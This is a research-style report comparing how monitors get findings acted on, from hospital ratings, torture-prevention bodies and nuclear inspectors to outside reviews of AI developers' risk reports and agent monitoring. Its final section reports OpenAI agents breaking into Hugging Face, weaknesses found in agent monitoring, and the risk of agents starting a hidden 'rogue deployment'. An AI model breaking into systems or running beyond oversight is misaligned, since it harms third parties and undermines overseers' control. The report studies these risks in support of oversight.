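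Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared these 24 hospitals with the other 98 general hospitals in the state. They randomly assigned the 98 to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. They dropped seven hospitals with inadequate data, which left 115.

The researchers did not randomise the 24 hospitals in the public report, which were included because they served the Alliance's area. So only the comparison between a private report and no report is a randomised experiment. The three groups did not differ significantly in size or earlier performance, but the Alliance had already been urging its hospitals to improve, which may have made them more responsive. The public-report hospitals also received more information about how other hospitals performed than the private group did,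 so publicity may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers surveyed the hospitals after about nine months. In *Hospital Performance Reports*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) used state records to see what had changed after two years. They focused on obstetrics, where the original ratings varied most.

| Result in obstetrics | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
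| Improvement activities under way after nine months, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce bleeding after delivery, after nine months | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low-scoring hospitals that still scored worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

The 2005 paper describes the last figure only as almost two-thirds, but 7 of 12 reproduces the result of its statistical test. Low-scoring hospitals with a private report knew as much about their obstetric results as those in the public report, but were far less likely to work on reducing the bleeding that hospitals said caused many of the low scores. After two years they had done no better than hospitals that received no report. Some very poor scores improve by chance, and five of the 12 hospitals without a report also improved.

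Another analysis of the same hospitals was much less favourable to publication. When Hibbard and colleagues looked at low and high scorers together and adjusted for hospital size, both public and private reports led to more improvement than no report, but did not differ significantly from each other. The main reason for the lack of difference was that one large regional hospital in the public group had fallen in its rating. Without that hospital, the public group improved significantly more than the private group. The researchers published both results, but the second is fragile because it depends on leaving out one hospital after seeing its score.

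The survey may be biased because hospitals described their own efforts, and those in the public report had more reason to exaggerate. Of the people contacted at those hospitals, 75% replied, compared with 52% in the group without a report. Hospitals can also exaggerate their results in the state records, though less easily. When Hibbard and colleagues asked staff at the publicly rated hospitals how their scores would improve, 15% cited only changes in how they coded their records. Publication can lead an organisation to improve its numbers instead of its work, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its stress test.

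The researchers examined 2,234 hospital stays in the year before and the year after publication, and found no shift of patients towards better-rated hospitals. But staff at low-scoring hospitals resented the report and expected it to damage their public image. Staff at the publicly rated hospitals rated the validity of the data 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 among those who received private reports, and staff at the lowest-scoring hospitals were the most critical. They still worked on the problems, so anger at a public report does not always stop people from acting on it.

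### Confidentiality that can end

A monitoring body does not have to choose between permanent secrecy and immediate publication. The ICRC calls its own confidentiality conditional on the authorities' commitment to take account of its recommendations. If private talks fail, it may discreetly ask other governments or organisations with influence to help, provided they also keep the matter confidential. It may also announce that its dialogue with the authorities is going badly, without giving details of the problems or its recommendations. It will publicly condemn specific violations only if all four of these conditions hold:

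- the violations are major, and either repeated or likely to be repeated;
- delegates saw them, or reliable and verifiable sources establish that they happened and on what scale;
- private talks, and any appeal to third parties, have failed to stop them;
- publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The ICRC can address much of the case against confidentiality by publicly announcing that the authorities are not responding properly in their dialogue with it, while keeping its findings private. It says that its silence might otherwise look like approval.

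But the ICRC alone decides whether the conditions hold, and it sets no deadline for private talks to succeed. The condition about failed talks is particularly hard to apply when the authorities fix some problems and leave others. At Abu Ghraib the delegates had seen the treatment themselves, so the evidence was strong enough, but the ICRC still believed private talks were working.

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) has a more formal procedure. The Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture and Inhuman or Degrading Treatment* (1987) obliges member states to let the committee visit any place where a public authority holds people. A government can ask for a postponement only in exceptional circumstances, such as an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. After each visit the committee sends the government a confidential report and asks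 for a written response. In a letter about a 1996 visit to Turkey, the CPT gave the government six months to report what action it had taken. The government can have the committee's report published at any time.

If a government doesn't cooperate or refuses to improve the situation, Article 10(2) allows the committee to make a public statement. It must first hear the government's views, and two-thirds of its members must agree. The committee regards this as a last resort. The CPT's web page *Public statements* lists ten between 1992 and 2021, about five countries. The small number could mean that the threat usually works, or that the committee is slow to carry it out.

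Most governments chose to publish the committee's reports in its early years. By the time of its annual report on 1996, they had published 44 of 60, and the CPT expected most of the others to follow. But governments with serious abuses to hide can decline. Russia allowed only four reports from 30 visits to be published, according to the CPT (2025).

### Turkey, from private reports to public statements

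The committee first used Article 10(2) against Turkey, about 27 months after its first visit there. The CPT's *Public statement on Turkey* (1992) reports that in September 1990 delegates found that detectives in the anti-terror departments in Ankara and Diyarbakır frequently tortured suspects. The committee recommended access to lawyers and doctors, shorter periods in custody and immediate action in those two departments. When delegates returned a year later, torture in both had not decreased.

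The committee then asked for an independent investigation. The Turkish authorities gave the task to a parliamentary commission that lacked the necessary powers and expertise. Its members made brief visits to police headquarters in Ankara but did not visit the department in Diyarbakır. Separately, the Ministry of the Interior left the police forces under suspicion to investigate themselves.

Private reporting did bring some improvements. The authorities improved physical conditions in police cells, and the committee was largely satisfied with its talks about prisons, where it had heard almost no allegations of torture. The ICRC similarly reported that the authorities in Iraq had dealt with some material problems but that more serious ones remained. Officials may find it easier to accept criticism of cell conditions than of an interrogation method they consider useful. However, ill-treatment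 at Camp Cropper also declined sharply after a private ICRC paper.

On 2 October 1992 the committee began the Article 10(2) procedure for making a public statement. Turkey asked it not to make one, but during a third visit delegates found a bed with eight straps in an Ankara interrogation room and equipment for hanging people by the arms in Diyarbakır. The committee issued its statement on 21 December.

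Four years later the CPT issued another public statement. According to *Public statement on Turkey* (1996), the prime minister had ordered measures to protect detainees in 1995, but the police did little more than claim to follow them. In September 1996 the committee's doctors examined seven people who had recently been in the custody of Istanbul's anti-terror police. All seven had damaged arms, consistent with their accounts of prolonged hanging, and two had lost the use of both arms. Neither the 1992 statement nor the private reports before and after it had stopped torture.

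The dates suggest that Turkish officials responded to the prospect of publicity or a difficult meeting. The Ministry of the Interior recognised detainees' right to a doctor of their choice on 21 September 1992, the day before a round of talks with the committee. In 1996 the government sent parliament a bill to shorten police custody on 27 November, and two days later announced surprise inspections of police stations. The committee's second public statement followed on 6 December. The timing may be coincidental, and parliament had passed an early version of its 1992 custody reform before the committee threatened to go public. In any case, the committee had already complained that instructions to the police had little effect in practice.

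Turkey's record later improved. *CPT praises Turkey's improved record on Torture, but says problems still remain*, an article in the newspaper Dünya, quotes a report in which the committee said the widespread ill-treatment of the 1990s had disappeared. The committee partly credited medical examinations of detainees, a safeguard it had long urged Turkey to strengthen. But Turkey was also promising reforms in order to join the European Union, according to *Torture in Turkey* by KHRP, a Kurdish human rights group. Membership was a much larger reward than good relations with the committee, and it is impossible to separate the committee's influence from that of the prospect of membership. The improvement was not permanent. Reports on visits in 2017 and 2019 again contained allegations of abuse, according to the news website Turkish Minute.

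One of the public statements gave a British minister official evidence to quote, an effect that did not depend on the Turkish police. In February 1997 a member of the House of Lords asked the government what the committee had found in Turkey and whether diplomats meeting in Geneva would be able to read the full report, according to UK Parliament (1997). The minister could answer the question about the findings because the committee had published a statement two months before.

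### Publication without pressure

Belgium's government did not act on published recommendations. From 2005 the CPT asked it to guarantee prisoners basic services, such as regular meals and access to health care, during prison staff strikes. The CPT's *Public statement concerning Belgium* (2017) notes that the earlier reports and the government's replies were on the committee's website. But in 2016 strikes disrupted most prisons in the French-speaking areas for almost two months.

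The committee had begun the Article 10(2) procedure in March 2014, and seven months later a new coalition government promised a guaranteed minimum service. The government had still not delivered it when the committee made its statement in July 2017. Belgium later created the service, according to Cliquennois and Nederlandt, who also credit the European Court of Human Rights.

Posting a report on a website is a much weaker form of publicity than printing a ranking in the local newspaper. Hibbard and colleagues thought that publication would work elsewhere only if the report circulated widely, readers could see at once which hospitals did well or badly, and hospitals expected another report within a year or two. A long report on one country's prisons, which few people read, does not meet the first two conditions.

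### What publicity could cost in access

The Wisconsin figures allow a rough estimate of how much lost access would cancel out the benefit of publication. The estimate assumes that every organisation admits monitors who report privately, but some refuse those who publish. Publication then leads to more improvement overall only if enough organisations still admit monitors who publish.

| Wisconsin result used | Improved after a public report | Improved after a private report | Share that must still admit monitors |
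|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers in obstetrics | 88% | 33% | More than 38% |
| All hospitals with obstetric scores | About 33% | About 25% | More than about 75% |
| All hospitals, adjusted for size | No clear difference | No clear difference | Nearly all |

The answer depends heavily on which result one trusts. The 38% figure comes from only 23 hospitals. Organisations with the worst problems are the most likely to refuse access, so even a small loss of access could be serious.

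It is unclear how many would refuse. Turkey objected to the two public statements but continued to admit the committee for decades. Russia decided in 2025 to leave the convention, after five public statements. But the Council of Europe had already expelled it in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, so the statements may have had little to do with that decision. Both countries had accepted the committee's visits by treaty, which made refusal harder than it would be for a government that had merely invited the ICRC.

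The argument about access applies more strongly to AI developers than to the Wisconsin hospitals, because a developer that invites outside evaluators can usually choose not to invite them again. An evaluator's findings may also include trade secrets and dangerous details, neither of which appeared in the hospital ratings.

For such findings, the ICRC's announcement about a failing dialogue is a better model than a hospital ranking. An evaluator and a company could agree that if the company had not adequately answered a serious finding after 60 days, the evaluator would say so publicly without describing the finding. The company would risk its reputation by ignoring the finding, but would not have to reveal its secrets. Attackers would still learn from the announcement that a weakness existed, and some companies might refuse the terms. The evidence from hospitals and prisons makes the arrangement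 worth trying, but those organisations differ from such companies in why they care about their reputations and in their power to keep monitors out.

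## Which reporting channels get a finding to the top and get an answer?

Most monitoring bodies treat publication as a last resort, so a finding usually has to reach decision-makers through a private channel. The best evidence on what makes private reports work comes from medicine, where researchers have randomly assigned doctors to receive reports on their own work. No such trials exist for reports to chief executives or boards. But nuclear power, internal audit, securities law and Delaware company law each have a way of getting bad news to the top, and each of these methods has failed or could fail at a different point.

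### Trials of feedback to doctors

In audit and feedback, someone measures how often a doctor or nurse follows a recommended practice, compares the result with a standard and tells them how they did. The 2026 version of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviews the medical evidence up to June 2020 and covers 292 randomised trials.

In 177 of these trials, researchers compared feedback with no feedback on yes-or-no measures, such as whether a doctor ordered a recommended test. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the measures did not improve, and another quarter improved by 8.6 points or more. When the reviewers gave larger trials more weight, the average improvement was 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2. If a clinic had been treating 60 patients in 100 correctly, feedback would typically raise that to between 63 and 66.

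These gains are small given how little stood in the way of the reports. The person who received a report was usually the one who could act on it. Most recipients were physicians, and most findings concerned the drugs they prescribed or the tests they ordered, which they could change at the next appointment. A finding about a prison or a bank has to get past several people before it reaches anyone with that much control. But a doctor who learns that she prescribes slightly too many antibiotics has less reason to change than a prison governor who learns of a fire risk.

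Cochrane found larger effects when:

- the data described the recipient's own work, not a team's;
- the report compared the recipient with top performers or a benchmark;
- a respected colleague who already knew the recipient took part in delivering it;
- the recipient could discuss the results as well as read them;
- someone helped the recipient to use the report, and it came with a specific plan of action.

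Recipients who started from a low level also improved more. Comparing people with the average of their peers made no clear difference, nor did the number of things measured or a plan the recipient had helped write. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, although the reviewers had expected it to work better. Researchers may have chosen repeated feedback for more stubborn problems, or recipients may have tired of it.

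Most of these results come from comparing one trial with another, so trials with action plans may have differed in other ways too. Trials that directly compared different versions of feedback indicate that comparing recipients with their peers works better than giving no comparison, and that it helps to make the most urgent items easy to identify and act on.

### Nuclear inspectors and the chief executive

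The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has used several of these methods on people far more powerful than the doctors. The American nuclear industry formed INPO after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Its teams inspect each plant and present their findings privately to the utility's chief executive. They also grade the plant, and in the 1980s the worst grade was 5.

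In his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the utilities' chief executives met once a year and INPO's president showed them all each utility's latest grades. The title refers to the industry's belief that an accident at any plant would endanger the whole industry. Grades also affect what a utility pays the industry's collective insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut a plant, or delay starting it, until they had fixed specific safety problems.

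Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, was much less responsive. INPO's letters about it would normally have stayed private, but John Austin, president of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, sent the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a set covering three years (Austin, 1988).

In January 1985 INPO told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that many of the plant's faults were long-standing and that its managers were unwilling to confront staff who fell short. A year later it gave the plant the worst grade. INPO had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit, and only three others had received that grade.

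Everett's managers came to the January 1986 meeting well prepared. INPO's team had recorded 431 shortcomings, and the managers successfully challenged four or five, which the discussion then focused on. Six days later, Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to Everett that the managers were using their knowledge to convince him that things were fine. Pate argued that even if a fifth of the 431 items were wrong, Peach Bottom would still have far more shortcomings than most plants. He added that nothing would improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change.

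Everett answered that Pate had misread the meeting, and that his own staff had questioned debatable findings to help INPO improve its inspections. He also accepted that the plant's management needed significant improvement, and described a programme already under way. This reply would have satisfied any rule that only required the company to respond. The long list of findings had also made it easier for the managers to defend themselves, because a few errors in it could distract from the rest.

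A smaller INPO team returned in April and saw improvement in several areas, but also much of the same conduct. In the control room, a technical adviser kicked the operator of a running reactor behind the knee, which made his legs buckle. Neither supervisor in charge reprimanded the adviser. In June the NRC fined the company $200,000 over operators' errors, and its chairman later met Everett in private. That autumn INPO raised the plant's grade by one step, although its count of long-standing issues had fallen only from 26 in 1984 to 23.

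On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down. It had confirmed reports that operators sometimes slept on duty or left the control room unattended, according to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). The reports came from engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first told the company's managers, without success.

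INPO's letters from before the shutdown describe lax supervision in detail but do not mention sleeping. Operators are more likely to stay awake while inspectors are in the building, whereas the General Electric engineers worked alongside the operators on every shift.

### When the board read it

After the shutdown, a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board asked Pate for a briefing. He told the directors in August 1987 that the company had not changed its basic approach to running nuclear plants and that any improvements were unlikely to last.

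In September Austin told Pate that outside consultants had found that the problems were confined to Peach Bottom. The next day the consultants' president told Pate that the problems originated in the head office, and that he had clearly told Everett and Austin so some weeks earlier. Pate did not accuse anyone of dishonesty, but took this as another sign that the executives could not face the problem. He learned of the discrepancy only because he spoke to the consultants directly.

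When INPO presented more findings in October, Everett asked, in front of nearly all his senior nuclear managers, what amounted to why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to let INPO read its internal investigation of the sleeping operators. After Pate insisted, an INPO manager found a seven-inch stack of interview records and no written analysis. At least one witness said everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

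On 11 January 1988, Pate wrote to the board's committee that executives had had "more than ample warning" and that the head office was responsible. The company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs, but apparently nobody at headquarters. Pate enclosed copies for every director and asked the company to give the letter to its nuclear insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. This let INPO keep its promise of confidentiality and still reach those with power over the company, because the company could withhold the letter from them only by openly refusing.

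Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, saying it raised "no new substantive issues". He was largely right, since INPO had been telling executives much the same thing for three years, and the letter differed mainly in who read it. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. Two weeks later an executive on loan from another utility took charge of the company's nuclear operations, according to NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management* (1988). On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire in April, according to NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988).

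The letter probably hastened these departures, but there were other pressures too. Both reactors had been idle for nine months, and the NRC's chairman had told Everett at a public meeting that he was nowhere near ready to authorise a restart. In a later assessment, the NRC wrote that the company responded comprehensively only after "considerable prodding" by the NRC and other outside organisations. INPO had no power to shut the plant, and its private reports had achieved little before the NRC shut it. William Reilly, who co-chaired the inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said INPO's work was a complement to government regulation and "not a substitute" for it.

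The weakness of INPO's channel is that it starts with the chief executive, who may be responsible for the problem. At Peach Bottom, INPO went over Everett's head, but it had no rule for when it had to do so. INPO's own board consists entirely of nuclear utility executives, who might hesitate to press a colleague, although they have a reason to because an accident at one utility could hurt them all.

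That shared interest may not be enough in other industries. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the American Petroleum Institute, which writes many of the oil industry's safety standards, was compromised because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator".

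### Internal auditors and their two bosses

Internal auditors know their company better than visiting inspectors do, but they work for it. To protect them, companies usually give the head of internal audit two reporting lines. The head reports to a senior manager, preferably the chief executive, on everyday administration such as expenses and office space, and to the board or its audit committee on the audit work.

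Under the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the board approves the internal auditors' plan and budget and makes the final decision on hiring or dismissing their head. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say that the auditors' independence comes from their direct line to the board, and that internal audit is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information.

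Suppose auditors find that the fire alarms in a factory have not worked since March. They discuss this with the manager, who either agrees to repair them by a set date or explains why she is willing to accept the risk. The auditors report the finding and her answer to senior managers and the board, and later confirm that the alarms work. If they believe she has accepted more risk than the company can tolerate, they must raise this with senior managers first, and then with the board if senior managers do not resolve it.

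The reporting line to the board gives directors an account that does not come from the managers being criticised. The directors of the Countess of Chester Hospital had no such account when their chief executive told them the reviewers had recommended no immediate action. Internal auditors could not have judged the medical evidence, but they could have listed the six recommendations that the report called immediate.

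In practice, the reporting lines to the board and to management can conflict. In 2015, some chief internal auditors reported that they had been told to omit or change important findings, even though their profession already recommended a direct line to the board. A manager with no authority over a finding can still delay hiring for the audit team, hand over records slowly, or make it clear that a critic will not be promoted. The line to the board helps only if auditors use it before a manager has softened the finding, so the standards also call for the chief internal auditor to meet the board without managers present.

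The channel also ends at the board. The auditors' job is to make sure the board knows, so if directors decide to do nothing, the standards treat the matter as settled. At Silicon Valley Bank, the board did not press managers for results, and examiners considered the internal audit department seriously deficient. Better reporting lines alone would not have fixed either problem.

### An auditor's duty to go to the regulator

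Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, added by Congress in 1995, gives outside auditors of American listed companies a way to report a finding beyond the board. It applies when an auditor comes across a possible illegal act while auditing a company's accounts, such as an apparent bribe to win a contract.

| Trigger | Who must act, and how | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor learns that an illegal act has or may have occurred | The auditor determines whether it is likely, and how it could affect the accounts | None stated |
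| An illegal act is likely, and is not clearly inconsequential | The auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows | As soon as practicable |
| The auditor concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or resignation | The auditor reports these conclusions to the full board | As soon as practicable |
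| The board receives that report | The company notifies the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gives the auditor a copy of the notice | One business day |
| The auditor does not receive the copy in time | The auditor sends its own report to the SEC | One more business day |

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC. If the auditor hasn't received a copy of the notice by then, it must send its report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday, whether or not it also resigns.

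The auditor must act if it does not receive a copy of the company's notice to the SEC, and does not have to investigate whether the company contacted the SEC. The company knows that staying silent will gain it only a day, and that the SEC will then hear the auditor's version first.

The law also deals with some of the auditor's reasons for keeping quiet. Private parties cannot sue an auditor over the conclusions in a report that Section 10A required it to send to the SEC, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee, not its management, has been responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor.

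However, the strict deadlines start late. An auditor might first spend months deciding whether an act was illegal, and then whether the company's response was timely and appropriate. Both are matters of judgement, and the company is still paying the auditor's fees. An auditor that wants to avoid a confrontation can accept a weak remedy, and then it never has to report to the full board or the SEC.

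Section 10A also covers only a narrow class of problems. It applies to illegal acts, and a dangerous machine or an incompetent surgeon may not involve one. An illegal act that endangers people may have no material effect on the accounts, in which case the auditor still has to tell the audit committee, but Section 10A doesn't require anyone to tell the SEC.

### Directors who did not hear about the listeria

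All these channels depend on a board that is willing to listen. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them information about critical risks. The duty comes from the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors can breach it by making no such effort, or by deliberately ignoring the information their system produces. Shareholders enforce it by suing the directors on the company's behalf. They have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly, and for two decades judges dismissed most of these cases early.

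*Marchand v. Barnhill*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2019, was an exception. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to the shareholder who sued, government inspectors had been finding hygiene failures at its plants since 2009, and the company's own tests were finding listeria by 2013. Managers received these reports, but the board's minutes contained no sign that they had told the directors.

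The minutes contained one encouraging remark about food safety, that an outside firm's sanitation audit had gone well. The directors therefore heard this good news but not the reports that gave a much worse picture. The board met on 19 February 2015 and did not discuss listeria. Four days later the company began a limited recall.

Blue Bell's lawyers pointed out that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. The court did not think this was enough, because these arrangements informed managers and the directors had a duty to try to keep the board informed. The company made only ice cream, so food safety was central to its survival, yet the board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court allowed the lawsuit to proceed but did not rule that the directors were liable. As courts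 do at this stage, it assumed that the shareholder's allegations were true.

In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, employees' safety concerns went to review bodies run by managers, which had no regular way to pass them to the board. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not routinely discuss the subject. It held its first call about the October 2018 crash more than three weeks afterwards, and directors did not have to join.

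The court allowed the case against Boeing's directors to proceed on claims that they had failed to set up a safety reporting system, and that they had then treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of a warning about the aircraft. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The company also agreed to appoint a director with safety experience and an ombudsperson for employees to take concerns to.

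These decisions make it less safe for directors not to hear bad news, because the lack of any record that the board discussed a critical risk can now be evidence against them. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a case about McDonald's, that senior managers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs upwards.

But the law sets a low standard. A board that makes a sincere but poor attempt has met its duty to try, and no rule sets how soon a finding must reach the directors or what they must do with it. Shareholders usually sue only after a disaster has reduced the company's value, and any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people who fell ill or the families of passengers. Lawyers may also advise a board to protect itself by asking for every safety report, which would overwhelm the directors as the Federal Reserve's notices once did.

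### Where each channel stops

| Channel | Addressee | Deadline | Duty to reply | Who checks | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | The chief executive, and sometimes the board | None fixed, but INPO returns sooner to poor performers | INPO expects one from its members | INPO, at its next visit | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs, an appeal to the board |
| Internal audit | Management and the board | The date agreed for each repair | Management agrees to act or accepts the risk | The internal auditors | The board decides, and the matter ends there |
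| Section 10A | Management, the audit committee, the board, then the SEC | One business day for the company, then one for the auditor | The company must notify the SEC | The auditor, then the SEC | The auditor goes to the SEC |
| Delaware oversight duty | The board | None | None | Shareholders, in court | A lawsuit, usually after the harm |

Section 10A has the only fixed deadlines in the table, and they apply to telling the regulator, not to correcting the problem. INPO and internal auditors do more to check whether a repair has worked, but neither can compel a repair. Delaware law gives directors a reason to want the other channels to work, but it does not deliver any particular report.

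A deadline like the one in Section 10A would have helped at the Royal Liverpool Hospital by making clear who had to act next. The Royal College of Physicians considered disclosure the hospital's duty. It threatened to tell the regulator about the unfinished audit of vasculitis patients but never did. The two could have agreed at the start that the hospital would finish the audit within three months or notify the regulator the next day, with a copy to the college. If no copy arrived, the college would have had to send its report to the regulator.

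An agreed deadline is easier to enforce than a judgement about whether a response was "timely and appropriate", but it works only for findings with a clear remedy. The college, for example, could have counted how many of the 400 patients the hospital had checked by the deadline. But INPO's main complaint about Philadelphia Electric was that its executives did not accept responsibility, and Everett could have met almost any deadline by reorganising again, whether or not that changed.

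## What have AI developers done with the outside reviews they received?

AI developers have responded most visibly to outside reviews when the remedy was a change of wording. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its risk reports after reviewers criticised them. OpenAI said it had repaired weaknesses that reviewers found in its systems, but the reviewers had not confirmed this when they published. METR did all of these reviews, some of them with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Each review covered a single document, an incident or a period of weeks, unlike the standing evaluator programmes that companies have begun since October 2026.

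### Corrections to Anthropic's own reports

A risk report is a developer's written argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a draft risk report on the danger that two Claude models might secretly act against people's wishes in ways that later led to disaster. METR received the full text, a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and answers to its follow-up questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

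An early version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, some of them new, so more than half of the original 23 no longer appeared. METR wrote that Anthropic's published report had addressed many of them. These findings took a shorter route than most findings about hospitals or banks. They reached the people writing the report, who revised it, and METR read the revision before publishing its review.

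The main disagreement remained. METR thought one of the models could in theory be reasoning towards harmful goals without Anthropic's tests making this obvious, though it considered this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was low. Anthropic could not have settled that question by editing its report. As at Silicon Valley Bank, a count of resolved issues mostly reflects the ones that are easiest to resolve.

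METR's next major disagreement with Anthropic was over the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. In its original review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

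Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so people who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as people who thought it was 49%. Five people chose a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

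Anthropic mentioned the five original answers in a technical document about the model, but the risk report presented the result as unanimous. Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Four of the five then gave a reassuring answer, and the fifth never gave a direct one. Some employees may feel pressure to be more reassuring in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

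METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions, one assessing Anthropic's Risk Report as it stood and the other assessing it as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. The second version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), dropped one minor issue and the complaint about the missing answer, but kept the judgement that the evidence was inadequate.

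Anthropic could correct the description of the survey in a sentence. METR's other criticisms called for more work:

- a survey with more respondents and an option for "very unlikely", such as less than 1%;
- neutral wording, since the survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out;
- an argument for why AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research;
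- attention to the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

The updated review records the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but does not prove that Anthropic made them. METR promised a further review if the revised report affected its opinions. It had used a similar arrangement in March for Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6. There, METR (2026) reviewed the public version of 11 February and then a revised document that Anthropic sent it on 3 March.

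Publishing both versions, rather than only the last, lets readers see what the reviewers objected to and which objections the company was willing to address. Outsiders could rarely make that comparison when the royal colleges reviewed British hospitals.

The process still took two months, from the start of METR's official review on 6 March to publication on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The risk report did not cover it, and neither did METR's agreement that the risk was very low. Brundage and colleagues warned about this problem. METR's advice on surveys could still improve the next report.

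### Repairs that the reviewers had not checked

Reviewers can check a corrected sentence by reading it. To check a repaired computer system, they usually need to get back inside the company.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI and examine how the company monitored its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI's computers, which never left the building. They found weaknesses in the monitoring.

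OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, the protections in live use. METR and Redwood said they had not verified this.

There are reasons to believe OpenAI's claim. The company was already expanding the monitoring system while the researchers were there, and it would gain little by leaving open a weakness that outsiders knew about. It also said the findings had "helped strengthen safeguards". But the claim covers only production safeguards, and readers of the news story can't tell how many findings concerned anything else. A company can also sincerely believe it has fixed a weakness when it has blocked only the method the reviewers used.

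A second visit would have been a better test, like the UK AI Security Institute's repeated probing of OpenAI's biological safeguards. In future agreements, METR and Redwood could ask for the right to return, perhaps for a day or two, once the company reports that it has finished its repairs. This would take much less time than the original three weeks because the reviewers would already know which attacks to repeat.

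OpenAI could also give a fuller public account without helping attackers, as it did when it responded to outside recommendations on gpt-oss. It could not safely describe each weakness in its monitoring, but it could publish the number of findings, how many it had fixed, and how many of those fixes an outsider had tested.

METR and Redwood also investigated an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its work, dates the published investigation to 26 August. OpenAI at first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. After they found gaps in the data behind earlier drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice to review more data and run more experiments. This response to criticism was useful and came early enough to improve the result.

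The investigators could examine only what happened between 7 and 13 July, and they had seven set questions to answer. Critics objected that the list left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI said it had restricted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. These limits may have helped the investigators finish in time to publish in August. But the Countess of Chester review showed that reviewers can answer the agreed questions and still miss the most important one. As in that review, the organisation under investigation had a say in the questions.

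### What METR agreed to leave out

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. The report examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down.

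Each company received a private report about itself and approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then published a single report on all four companies in May. The companies could not veto it, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

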